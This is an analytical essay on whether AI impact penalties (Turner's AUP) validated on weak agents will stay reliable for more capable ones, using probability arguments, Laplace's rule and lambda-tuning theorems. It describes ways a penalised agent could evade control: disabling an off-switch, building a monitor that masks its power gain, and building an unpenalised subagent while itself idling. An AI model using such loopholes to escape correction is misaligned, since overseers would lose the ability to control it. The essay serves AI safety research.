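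The reason is that a robust penalty and one that breaks later are equally likely to pass. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a pass is under one hypothesis than under the other, is therefore exactly 1, and the odds between the two stay at 2 to 5 even after a thousand passes. A pass can only take probability away from "does not work" and divide it between the other two in that proportion, so the engineers also become more confident that the penalty will break later, from 0.50 to 0.68. Their confidence that it is robust cannot rise above 0.286, which is the probability that the penalty is robust given that it works at this level (0.2 divided by 0.7). The engineers had to choose that number before they ran any tests.

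Real tests would usually raise confidence more slowly than in the table. A faulty penalty that passes one test by luck will probably also pass a similar second test, so the second pass is weaker evidence than if the tests were independent. And if the agent can recognise a test, it may pass even though the penalty would not restrain it in real use, which raises the chance that a faulty penalty passes from 0.1 towards 1.

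Engineers also usually try more than one version of a formula. If the idea behind the penalty does not work, but they try ten versions, each with an independent 0.1 chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 0.65. Finding a version that passes then raises confidence in robustness only from 0.20 to 0.22. Arbital adds the related worry that if nothing the engineers can build meets their original standard, somebody will eventually lower it. Turner and colleagues limited the problem of repeated attempts in SafeLife by tuning their settings on one task, so their results on the other three are better evidence.

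### Testing at rising levels

The engineers can learn more by testing more capable agents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten equal steps lead from a very weak agent to a superintelligent one, with human level at step 5. The engineers assign a probability of 0.08 to the penalty breaking at each step, for a total of 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 to it surviving all ten. They assume that a test at any step always reveals whether the penalty has broken by then.

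| Highest step passed | Probability of surviving all ten | Probability of breaking at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

Each pass at a new level rules out one possible break point. By step 5 the engineers have ruled out five, with a total probability of 0.40. The robust case has a probability of 0.20, which is a third of the remaining 0.60, so confidence in it is 33%. By step 9 only 0.28 remains, and confidence rises to 71%. Repeating the test at step 5 would rule out nothing more, so confidence would stay at 33%.

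Much of the gain in confidence comes from the later steps, when a mistake would do the most harm. To be 70% confident, an engineer has to test the penalty up to step 9, well beyond the level at which people can reliably correct the agent. The next step also becomes more dangerous with each success. If the penalty has a break point and it has not appeared in the first nine steps, it must be at the tenth.

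These results depend on spreading the risk evenly. Suppose instead that the engineers think step 6, the first beyond human level, is especially dangerous. They give a 0.35 probability to a break at that step and 0.05 to a break at each of the other nine, so the total is still 0.8. Passing step 5 then raises confidence only to 0.27, while passing step 6 raises it to 0.50. On these assumptions, one test just above human level raises confidence more than all the tests up to human level combined.

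### Laplace's rule of succession

A well-known rule for reasoning from a run of successes gives a more hopeful answer. Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession in the eighteenth century. Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt, in *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, set out its two assumptions. Every trial has the same unknown chance of success, independently of the others, and before any trials, all values of that chance between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After M successes and N failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is:

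(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After five passes and no failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 6/7 that the sixth trial will pass. If it does, the probability for the seventh is 7/8. The probability of five more passes in a row is 6/7 × 7/8 × 8/9 × 9/10 × 10/11 = 6/11, or about 55%, compared with 33% under the assumption that break points are evenly spread.

| Step | Laplace's rule | Evenly spread break points |
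|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86% | 87% |
| 7 | 88% | 85% |
| 8 | 89% | 82% |
| 9 | 90% | 78% |
| 10 | 91% | 71% |
| All five | 55% | 33% |

Each row gives the chance that the penalty passes that step if it has passed all the earlier ones. The two methods give almost the same chance for step 6 but diverge at later steps, because each pass makes the next one more likely under Laplace's rule and less likely if the break points are evenly spread.

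Before any tests, the rule gives ten passes in a row a probability of only 1/11, or 9%, compared with 20% in the other calculation. Its estimate becomes the higher one as tests are passed because it assumes that one success rate governs all ten steps, so a pass at step 2 is as informative about step 9 as about step 3. In Arbital's terms, the rule treats every level of capability as the same barrel, and people disagree about whether that is right.

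The rule also gives a probability of zero to the claim that every future trial will succeed, however long the run of successes. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) discuss this peculiar consequence in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed an alternative that gives the claim a positive probability. The factory's engineers could do something similar by giving a probability of 0.2 to the claim that the penalty never fails and spreading the other 0.8 over Laplace's range of success rates. Five passes would then raise the 0.2 to 0.6.

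With evenly spread break points, the same starting probability of 0.2 rose only to 0.33, because the rival hypotheses are different. A penalty that fails half the time at every level has a one in 32 chance of passing five tests, so five passes almost rule it out, but a penalty that breaks at step 8 is certain to pass all five. A long record of passes is therefore strong evidence against a penalty that is unreliable at every level, but no evidence against one that fails only above the tested range.

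Even if Laplace's assumptions held, a good record would not justify trusting the penalty for long. Zabell (1989) describes the philosopher C. D. Broad's result about an urn with a finite number of balls. If every ball drawn so far is black, the probability that all the balls are black is still small unless much of the urn has been drawn. If the factory agent passes a test every day for a year, Laplace's rule gives only about a 10% chance that it would pass every daily test for another nine years. A single failure of the penalty might be enough for a superintelligent agent to escape correction.

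The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. If the year of tests is a single trial, the chance of another good year is 2/3. If each month is a trial, it is 13/25, or 52%, and if each day is a trial, it is almost exactly half. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) proposed a modified rule for estimating how likely an event is from its past occurrences in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. The problem is worse for capability than for time, because there is no agreed unit for a step in capability. An engineer who divides the distance to superintelligence into ten steps has already judged how much can change within each step.

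Turner appealed to Laplace's rule in 2020, though about repairs to AUP rather than tests of it. Critics had repeatedly announced problems that they said doomed AUP, and each had turned out to be a fixable design issue. By Laplace's rule, he wrote, he would be surprised if the latest problem proved insurmountable. He conceded in a footnote that this problem had survived all his other improvements, which was some evidence that it was harder, though he did not think the evidence strong. It deserves more weight than he gave it, because researchers tend to fix the easy problems first, so the problems that remain are not a random sample.

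Laplace used his rule of succession to calculate odds of more than 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day, then remarked that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons. Similarly, an engineer who could explain why the penalty had to keep working at higher levels of capability would have a better reason for confidence than any number of successful tests could provide.

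### When a test fails

In the calculation with three hypotheses, a single failure would lower confidence in robustness from 0.20 to zero, because both kinds of penalty that work now are certain to pass. Real failures are less conclusive because a programming mistake can make a sound penalty fail its test. If that happens one time in twenty, a failure lowers confidence from 0.20 to 0.03, which is still a much larger change than the rise to 0.27 after a pass.

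The asymmetry follows from how likely each result was. The engineers expected a pass with a probability of 0.73, so a pass could not change their minds much. In the simpler version without programming mistakes, a pass raises confidence by 0.074 and a failure lowers it by 0.200. Multiplying the size of each change by the probability of its result gives 0.054 in both cases. These products must be equal, because otherwise the engineers would know before the test which way their opinion ought to move. Tests at human level are worth running mainly because they can expose a bad penalty before anyone relies on it.

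However, a weak agent's failure can mislead if the penalty depends on good predictions. Turner once listed reasons someone might be pessimistic about impact measures. One was that a measure might miss harmful actions unless the agent could predict at near human level. A weak agent may flood the factory floor only because it didn't foresee that opening a valve would flood it. A better predictor would compute a large penalty for opening the valve and leave it shut.

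To include this possibility in the calculation, suppose that 0.05 of the 0.20 probability of success above human level comes from penalties that need a good predictor, and that such a penalty has only a 0.1 chance of passing a test on a weak agent. A failed test then lowers confidence in success above human level to 0.14. If such penalties account for 0.10 of the 0.20, a failed test raises confidence to 0.25 and a passed test lowers it to 0.17, because passing makes it much less likely that the penalty is one that improves with the agent's abilities.

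Justifying that last set of numbers would take unusual faith in the benefits of better prediction, and a designer could excuse any failure by arguing that better prediction would fix it. The engineers should therefore find out why the test failed. The off-switch failure in the gridworlds carries over to more capable agents, because a brilliant agent using the same one-step comparison would compute the same negligible penalty. The trouble with extra auxiliary goals in SafeLife may not carry over if bad estimates caused it. Engineers could check that explanation by giving a weak agent a perfect model of its surroundings and seeing whether the failure disappears. A human-level agent's failure is harder to blame on poor prediction, because such an agent already predicts about as well as a skilled person.

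### The inputs that people dispute

People who accept this arithmetic can still draw very different conclusions from the same tests if they start with different probabilities for "works now, breaks later". The table below keeps the probability that the penalty does not work at 0.30 and changes only how the other 0.70 is divided.

| Robust | Breaks later | Robust after one pass | Limit at this level |
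|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

An optimist could defend the top row by noting that the AUP formula contains no term for the agent's intelligence, and that an enormous gain in power should register on almost any auxiliary goal. The bottom row is closer to the view Arbital attributes to people who expect alignment to be difficult. According to Arbital, they would say that if an AI behaved well in development and then turned out badly in the world, our surprise should be about 1 on a scale from 1 to 10, because they think they can already foresee several ways this might happen. Garrabrant was worried partly about speed. He expected that capabilities might soon grow by large amounts, which would take a penalty past the tested levels before anyone had examined it there.

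The other disputed input is how similar the two levels are. In the calculation with three hypotheses, this is the same dispute in another form, because someone who thinks a superintelligent agent is much like a human-level one will expect most penalties that work now to keep working. In the calculation with ten steps, it also affects how the risk is spread across the steps. One engineer may regard human level as an arbitrary point on a smooth scale and give every step the same 0.08. Her colleague may think that an agent changes in kind once it can outwit the people who check its work, and so put 0.35 on step 6. Successful tests up to step 5 can't settle their disagreement. They even slightly favour the colleague's view, because he gave five passes in a row a probability of 0.75 and she gave them 0.60.

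## Plans that only a more capable agent can find

The colleague who expects the penalty to fail just above human level needs a reason for singling out that step, and the usual one is an argument about search with three premises. First, an agent carries out the plan with the highest penalised reward among those it can find. Second, a more capable agent can find more plans. Third, a penalty that ranks every plan in a small set correctly may misrank some plan in a larger one. If all three are true, the successor at the paperclip factory may carry out a harmful plan that the first agent never found.

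The table below gives an example with invented numbers and a penalty strength of 0.5.

| Plan | Task reward | Measured gain in power | Penalised reward | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retime the machines | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Buy a rival factory | 3 | 8 | −1 | −5 |
| Seize the wire industry through a loophole | 10 | 0 | 10 | −1,000 |

An agent that can think of only the first three plans chooses to retime the machines. The penalised rewards rank those three plans in the same order as the plans' value to people, so engineers who checked every plan the agent considered would find no fault in the penalty. Under the same formula, an agent that can also think of the fourth plan chooses it.

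Arbital expresses the same idea in symbols. Let U be the quantity the agent maximises, which here is the penalised reward. Let V be the value of the outcome to people, with zero set at the outcome of never running the AI. Π₁ is the set of plans the agent can invent while it is weak, and Π₂ is the wider set it can invent later. Call the plan in Π₁ with the highest expected U π₁, and the corresponding plan in Π₂ π₂. The trouble arises when

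E[V | π₁] > 0 and E[V | π₂] < 0.

Both expectations use the AI's own beliefs, so the second inequality describes a deliberate choice. The stronger agent correctly foresees an outcome that people would hate, and chooses the plan because U is high. The first inequality involves no deceit, because the weak agent and its programmers both expect a good result.

The argument shows that this can happen to a penalty, but not that it will happen to any particular one. A more capable agent does not always have more plans to choose from. A chess program can play far better than any human and still consider only legal moves, because its designers fixed the set in advance, so it never tries to distract its opponent or tamper with the clock. If engineers could restrict the factory agent as tightly, they would have much less to fear from its successor. But the agent writes software and negotiates with suppliers,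 and there is no short list of the actions that work can involve.

A wider search can also make the chosen plan's score less accurate. If U measures V imperfectly, choosing the plan with the highest U favours plans that U overrates, an effect Arbital calls Goodhart's Curse. Suppose each plan's true value and measurement error are independent draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, U overrates the top-scoring plan out of ten by 1.1, out of a thousand by 2.3 and out of a million by 3.4.

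On these assumptions, however, the true value of the chosen plan rises by exactly the same amounts, so a wider search still does people more good. A wider search does harm only if the most overrated plans also tend to be the worst. This is true of loopholes in a power penalty, because the measurement error grows with the amount of power the penalty misses.

### Why patching leaves gaps

When engineers discover a loophole, changing the formula to close it may not help much. Arbital explains why with a fable about programmers who reward an AI for making people smile. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing its assigned tasks well. Later it controls some simple robots and discovers tickling. The programmers change its goal to rule out tickling, and the AI seems fine again until it learns enough about people to think of giving them heroin.

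Tickling scored well because the goal counted smiles, whatever caused them. The patch lowered tickling's score but didn't change how the goal counted smiles, so the best remaining plan was likely to be very similar to tickling. Arbital calls such a plan the nearest unblocked strategy.

The programmers can also patch only the failures they have seen or imagined. Arbital notes that a function often takes its largest values at the extreme corners of its range of inputs, so the most efficient way to make "smiles" may be to build tiny molecular smiley faces. A wider set of plans has more such corners. A square has four corners, but a twenty-dimensional cube has more than a million. Programmers who have checked the extreme plans a weaker agent can find have therefore learned little about the additional ones a more capable agent can find.

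Forbidding tickling adds an exception to a bad measure. A better repair would replace the measure, and Turner attempted repairs of that kind in 2020.

### Turner's repairs

Turner considered an agent so capable that it could instantly work out the best policy for any goal. He chose survival as the auxiliary goal, which gives 1 point for every step on which the agent is running and 0 otherwise. This looks like a good measure of power, because an agent with money, copies of itself and control over its surroundings is harder to switch off. The penalty rises if the agent hoards resources, avoids shutdown or takes over the world. Turner thought that if the formula compared the results after a week's wait, the penalty would reflect the gain in power in all the classic stories of AI catastrophe.

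He then described a loophole in which the agent builds a machine that monitors the agent's behaviour. If the agent starts trying to maximise its own survival, the machine holds the agent's chances of survival down to what they were before.

The loophole works because attainable utility is hypothetical. The formula computes how long the agent would survive if it pursued survival from now on, and in that case the machine would intervene. Suppose that, without the machine, taking control of the factory's suppliers would raise attainable survival from 10 to 40. With the machine, it stays at 10, so the penalty is zero. But the agent is pursuing paperclips, so the machine never intervenes and the agent can use all of its new power.

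Turner's first repair was to drop the auxiliary goal and measure attainable utility for the agent's own task. He reasoned that an agent usually seeks power to achieve its own goal. If that goal is making paperclips, a penalty based on the agent's ability to survive can miss an increase in its ability to make paperclips, and measuring that ability directly avoids the mismatch.

However, the agent maximises the penalised reward, not the plain reward, so its ability to earn penalised reward might rise sharply while its ability to earn plain reward stayed the same. Turner showed that any such rise has a limit. The penalty only subtracts, so the penalised reward an agent can attain from any state is at most the plain reward it can attain from there. He acknowledged that the attainable penalised reward could still rise to that limit, but did not think this was a serious problem.

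The change created a new problem by penalizing the agent for doing its job. An agent that makes a paperclip has one more paperclip than if it had done nothing, and the formula counted this as a gain in ability. So Turner left out the immediate reward and compared only what the agent could attain afterwards. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe for the agent to get as much reward as it can in a single step.

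The next repair changed the penalty's divisor. The original formula divided by the utility the agent could attain after inaction. This number grows as the agent becomes more powerful, so the penalty for a given gain shrinks. Turner thought an agent might raise its attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.9 of the maximum just by being useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, whereas going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power away from people. The original formula would penalize the harmless gain more, because it is 80% of its starting value and the dangerous gain is only 10%. Turner replaced the divisor with the amount the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step.

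Finally, Turner penalised only increases in attainable utility. Removing the auxiliary goals had removed the reason for penalising losses. He also did not want to penalise caution, and a cautious agent often has to pass up the plans that would serve its task best, which lowers its attainable utility.

The result was:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × max(E[V_R after a] − E[V_R after inaction], 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, inaction))

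V_R is the attainable utility for the agent's own task. The top of the fraction is the expected gain in V_R from taking the action instead of doing nothing for one step, or zero if there is no gain. The bottom is how much the agent loses by doing nothing for that step. If it loses nothing, because doing nothing is already the best choice, the agent does nothing.

Suppose the factory agent could produce 100 more tonnes of paperclips if it acted as well as possible from today, or 99 if it spent today idle. Ignoring the discount factor, the divisor is the difference, 1. If the agent spends today ordering new machines, it makes nothing today but can still make 100 tonnes afterwards. That is 1 tonne more than after idling, so the penalty is λ, whereas the old divisor would have made it about a hundredth of λ. If the agent instead runs its existing machines, it makes 0.6 tonnes today and can still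 make 99.1 afterwards. That is 0.1 tonnes more than after idling, so the penalty is a tenth of λ. In this case the formula favours the modest plan, as Turner intended.

### The off-switch test

Turner tested the final formula on the off-switch gridworld, where the original had failed. With the original, the agent that learned by trial and error disabled the switch and finished the level whenever λ was 1 or less. With the final formula, it resisted correction only when λ was 0.125 or less.

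The difference comes from when each formula penalises the agent. Under the original formula, the only sizeable penalty was for reaching the goal. The final formula penalises the agent for following the best route to the goal, but not for finishing the task. For example, a penalty of λ on each of eight moves would cancel a reward of 1 when λ is 0.125.

This is an improvement, and it shows that the new divisor keeps the penalty for disabling the switch from vanishing, but the test is small. An agent that leaves the switch alone in this game is switched off before it can finish, so we can't tell from it whether the penalty permits useful work. Turner said it was an open question whether the formula would encourage mild policies in richer environments. He also needed a way to choose λ for an agent that nobody could safely test by trial and error, and he relied on a separate theorem about penalty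 strength to do this.

### A second agent

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2017 proposal for low-impact AI, found a way round even the final formula by building on an objection from a reader named Ofer. Suppose the factory agent, A, builds a second agent, B, which pursues the same goal with no penalty. Once B exists, A can choose to do nothing forever. A's action then always matches the baseline, so its penalty stays at zero while B takes over the wire industry.

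A can design B to avoid the large penalty that one would expect A to incur while building it, since B makes so many more paperclips attainable. Suppose that B will be ready on day 10 if A works every day. A programs B so that, if it is ready on day 10, it spends that day restraining A and starts making paperclips on day 11. If A takes a day off, B will be ready on day 11, and A programs it to start at once. B therefore starts on day 11 whether A works today or idles, so the attainable utility is the same and the numerator of the fraction is zero. The same is true on every day of building.

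The plan has to be slightly worse than the best one available. If it were the best, A would lose nothing by idling, so the divisor would be zero, and under Turner's rule for that case A would do nothing. Armstrong assumed only that building B was close to the best plan.

Armstrong later identified the general problem. V_R(s) depends on which policies are open to the agent from state s, so an agent that can close off some of its own future policies can choose what V_R(s) will be. It can do this with a second agent that restrains it, or with the machine that watches for attempts at survival. Turner's change of goal blocked the trick through the survival measure but not through the comparison with inaction. Arbital's account of patching would predict this, even though Turner was trying to do something better than patching.

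Turner largely agreed with Armstrong and wondered whether some design would give the agent no reason to restrict itself. He had doubted that an agent would gain anything by building an all-powerful helper to keep its penalty steady, since it could probably do that by less drastic means. But he also thought the incentive to commit to permanent inaction as soon as possible was one of the main remaining problems.

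Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* works out which penalties a second agent can defeat. The answer depends heavily on the baseline. With the stepwise inaction baseline, a second agent can neutralise every kind of penalty he considered, including relative reachability. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never acted, a second agent defeats mainly the penalties on having too much power. But the more vulnerable stepwise baseline is the one that passed Turner and colleagues' tests on weak agents.

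One reader suggested removing the comparison with inaction. The agent would then have a reason to stop any human from becoming good at the goal being measured, because the formula doesn't distinguish a person from a second agent. Parents face a similar question when their child breaks a vase, and people settle it with complicated ideas about age and responsibility that a short formula leaves out. Turner replied that responsibility was a distraction and that simple measures had already worked in complex environments, but SafeLife, one of those environments, has no second agents.

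To use this loophole, an agent has to build or hire another capable agent, predict how it will behave, and arrange in advance for it to limit the first agent. The first agent also has to notice that its penalty depends on a comparison with idling. The agents in the gridworlds and SafeLife could do none of this. They would have behaved the same way whether or not the formula contained the loophole, so their good behaviour is no evidence either way.

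A human-level agent, by contrast, might find this loophole if it had the tools and a reason to look, since two people found it by thinking about the formula. Researchers can also put a ready-made second agent into a toy world and see whether a weak agent uses it. Human-level tests can therefore expose loopholes that take human ingenuity to find, but not those that no human-level agent would think of.

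### Krakovna's and Shah's objections

Other researchers thought Turner had made the penalty worse by measuring the agent's own goal. Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, argued that he had given up the main advantage of AUP, which is that a random auxiliary goal might happen to cover something people care about. The agent's own goal usually isn't what people want, and if it were, they would not need an impact penalty.

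She gave the example of an AI that earns its reward by designing new viruses in a laboratory. A virus that escaped by accident could kill most people on Earth without making the AI any better at designing viruses. The own-goal formula would penalise the AI for reading biology textbooks but not for causing the pandemic. Her example also counts against the catastrophic convergence conjecture, because nobody in it gains power. She noted that pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could all happen without anyone taking over the world.

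Krakovna also argued that the formula sets the reward and the penalty directly against each other, an objection she credited to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. She expected that changing λ would switch the agent between doing nothing and pursuing its goal at full strength, with no useful behaviour in between. She proposed a test in which the agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. A good penalty would have to produce the first outcome at some value of λ.

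The mathematics partly supports this objection. Suppose an action earns nothing now but is the best possible preparation for later. Its gain over idling then equals what the agent would lose by idling, so the fraction is 1 and the penalty is λ. The penalty is the same whether the best preparation is ordering a spare part or seizing an industry. For such actions, the final formula measures how close the agent comes to its best policy, and the amount of power cancels out. But the factory example also contained a modest action with a much smaller penalty, so the formula doesn't always rule out a middle course.

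Shah doubted that the idea behind the formula made sense. Turner wanted an agent to optimise for a goal without becoming more able to optimise for it. Shah thought that optimising for something over time already meant acting now to achieve more of it later. An agent barred from doing this could take only actions with an immediate benefit, and would be too short-sighted to be useful.

Turner answered with the example of a factory manager. The owner can tell the manager to make a lot of paperclips this month, but threaten to fire him if he increases production capacity or upgrades the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah replied that this worked only because the owner had named the forbidden actions. He asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to a steel that produces fewer defects. He also asked what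 it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner admitted that these were good questions and did not answer them there.

Shah preferred the original version with auxiliary goals. He thought it was a good proxy for power that would fail only in very strange circumstances or when an agent was actively trying to get around it, but he did not think this made it safe for a superintelligence. His view fits the test results well, since weak agents rarely create strange circumstances and can't search hard for ways around the formula.

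Turner conceded much of this, agreeing that his equations did not work as well as he would have liked and that the own-goal version was wildly unsuitable for problems like SafeLife. He defended that version only for superintelligent agents, where he was "slightly more optimistic" about it than about the alternatives. He argued that such an agent would avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it, because it would know that broken vases get it into trouble. He thought penalties with random auxiliary goals had a worse fault, since a superintelligent agent could hold their measurements constant and gain power unnoticed.

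However, the own-goal version had been tried on little besides the off-switch game, so the earlier successes in the gridworlds and SafeLife give it almost no support.

Turner also cited his record of meeting earlier objections as evidence, applying Laplace's rule to it. The argument about search gives another reason to discount that record. People found all of those problems, so the record shows only how well researchers can repair faults that people notice, while a superintelligent agent would be looking for the ones they had missed.

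### Do capable systems optimise consistently?

So far we have assumed that an agent reliably chooses the highest-scoring plan. The second-agent plan depends on this reliability more than most plans do, because the agent must follow a strange design for many steps and get the timing right. If capable systems tend to fail in muddled and inconsistent ways, they may be less likely to carry out such plans.

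Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how inconsistent the failures of language models are. They did the work through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats on every attempt, such as always picking the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that comes from giving different answers on different attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so 0 means the mistakes are perfectly consistent and 1 means all the error comes from variance.

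The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Some of these were leading models in the summer of 2025, but newer ones have since overtaken them. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired software, and answered questions such as whether they would accept being shut down. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task.

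Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were considerably more incoherent than shorter ones but about as accurate. On one question about being disconnected, chosen because it was among the most variable cases, Sonnet 4 changed its answer on almost every attempt.

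As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), their errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

The researchers also trained small models, from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning the models learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

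This somewhat supports the view that a more capable system won't automatically be a consistent optimiser. A superintelligent agent that often loses track of long plans would be less likely to complete the second-agent trick. Hägele and colleagues suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

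However, a loophole in a penalty is a different kind of failure, because an agent that exploits it is doing well on an objective its designers got wrong. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. They believe the second gap was not serious in their tasks. But where an objective is badly specified, they worry that this gap will come to make up most of the error as models become more capable, because the other errors shrink towards zero. The study therefore does little to reduce the worry about loopholes, and this last argument supports it.

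A model can have high incoherence on a check that it nearly always passes. Suppose that a model's code passes a particular automatic check in a fraction p of its attempts. By the definition used for the software tasks, the error on that check is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Incoherence is variance divided by error, which equals p, so it is 0.9 for a model that passes 90% of the time and 0.1 for one that passes 10% of the time.

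RobertM, a LessWrong contributor, made a similar point in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He argued that a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million counts as very incoherent, but it makes almost no mistakes, and nobody should expect it to be bad at pursuing goals. He also argued that larger models were equally or more coherent in most of the experiments, and that the small models in the imitation experiment had a high bias because they lacked ability, which is different from having the wrong goal.

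In a reply, the research team accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. An agent can be inconsistent across attempts and still follow a single plan consistently within each one, and the second-agent trick requires only consistency within an attempt.

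The result for longer reasoning is stronger, but it too has more than one explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that more answers to a question can look plausible after a long chain of reasoning than after a short one. If so, the extra scatter comes partly from the questions and is weaker evidence about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the single measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

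Even if the successor is inconsistent, that may not protect the factory for long. Suppose it completes a loophole plan on only 1% of its attempts. Over 300 independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 95%, and one success may be enough. Inconsistency can also decline. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, although an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again. RobertM points out that AI companies are working hard to build systems that reliably solve very hard problems over long periods.

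## Whether a penalty tuned on a weaker agent stays strong enough

A power penalty can't block a plan with no measured impact, however high λ is. It also fails to block a plan with some measured impact if the plan's reward outweighs the penalty. The engineers at the paperclip factory chose λ to suit their human-level agent, but its successor may find harmful plans with more reward and less measured impact. They could retune λ for the successor, but that is safe only under certain conditions.

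### Starting high and coming down

Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2020) describes a way to set the penalty's weight, λ, in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*. Engineers start with λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it slowly until the agent does something useful. If λ gets close enough to zero, the agent maximises its reward as if there were no penalty, so the engineers have to stop after it begins to choose reasonable plans and before it chooses a catastrophic one. Turner proved that they can do this if catastrophic plans have a sufficiently higher measured impact than reasonable ones.

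The theorem assumes an agent that chooses from a finite set of plans. Each plan has a value u between 0 and 1, for how well it achieves the stated goal, and a measured impact I, which is 0 for doing nothing and never negative. The agent carries out the plan with the highest u − λI. The engineers need four numbers:

- I_cat: every catastrophic plan has at least this much measured impact.
- I_sat: no reasonable plan has more measured impact than this. Plans that another plan beats on value without having more impact don't count, because the agent never chooses them.
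- u_high: the value of the best reasonable plan.
- u_low: the lowest value that still counts as reasonable.

Once λ falls below (u_high − u_low) / I_sat, the best reasonable plan scores higher than doing nothing and higher than any other plan worth less than u_low. No catastrophic plan can outscore doing nothing until λ falls below 1 / I_cat, because no plan is worth more than 1. The agent therefore chooses a reasonable plan first if

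I_cat / I_sat > 1 / (u_high − u_low)

Suppose every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best reasonable plan is worth 0.3 more than the worst. If I_sat is 1, the agent starts doing reasonable work by the time λ falls to 0.3 and can't choose a catastrophe until λ falls to 0.1, so the engineers have a threefold margin. If the reasonable plans differed in value by less than 0.1, a tenfold difference in impact would not satisfy the condition.

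The real margin is usually wider, because by then a catastrophe has to outscore the reasonable plan as well as inaction. Turner compares this to choosing between mowing a lawn, which pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper round, which pays $45 for four. The newspaper round pays $11.25 an hour on average, but its three additional hours bring in only $25 more than mowing, or about $8.33 an hour. Someone who values an hour at $10 should therefore mow the lawn. By the same reasoning, if the worst reasonable plan in the example is worth 0.4, no catastrophe can score highest until λ falls to about 0.067, and the margin is 4.5.

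The theorem gives a ratio but no starting point. The unit of impact is arbitrary, so a λ of 1 may already be too low. Turner suggests choosing a meaningful unit. The engineers could start with 1/λ equal to the measured impact of making one paperclip, and raise 1/λ by the same amount each time.

### A worked case

Suppose that doing nothing has a value and an impact of 0, a reasonable plan has a value of 0.5 and an impact of 1, and a catastrophic plan has a value of 1 and an impact of 10. At a λ of 0.4, they score 0, 0.1 and −3, so the agent chooses the reasonable plan. If the engineers start with a high λ and lower it, the agent does nothing until λ falls below 0.5, then chooses the reasonable plan until λ falls below about 0.056, when it switches to the catastrophic one. The engineers can stop anywhere in that ninefold range, but they could miss it if their steps are too large. An engineer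 who started at 5.2 and divided λ by ten each time would go from 0.52, where the agent does nothing, to 0.052, where it chooses the catastrophic plan.

A more capable agent then finds a different catastrophic plan, which also has a value of 1 but a measured impact of only 1.5. At a λ of 0.4, this plan has the highest score, 0.4, so the agent chooses it. Starting again from a high λ and lowering it doesn't help. The new plan's score rises above zero once λ falls below about 0.67, where the reasonable plan still scores −0.17, so the first thing the agent does is carry out the catastrophic plan.

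| Impact of the catastrophic plan | Agent does nothing | Agent chooses the reasonable plan | Agent chooses the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | λ above 0.5 | λ from 0.056 to 0.5 | λ below 0.056 |
| 3 | λ above 0.5 | λ from 0.25 to 0.5 | λ below 0.25 |
| 1.5 | λ above 0.67 | Never | λ below 0.67 |

If the catastrophe has an impact of 3, re-tuning does help. Suppose the engineers had lowered λ to 0.2 for the weaker agent. At that λ, the new catastrophe scores 0.4 and the reasonable plan scores 0.3, so the stronger agent would choose the catastrophe. If the engineers started again from a high λ and lowered it gradually, the agent would choose the reasonable plan first.

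The case with an impact of 1.5 doesn't contradict the theorem. With these values, the theorem applies only if catastrophes have more than twice the impact of the reasonable plan, and this one has only 1.5 times. Whether that condition holds is hard to know, because I_cat has to be correct for every plan the agent could find, and the engineers can examine only the plans that they or their current agent have found. When a more capable agent adds plans to the set, the lowest impact among the catastrophic ones can fall but can't rise.

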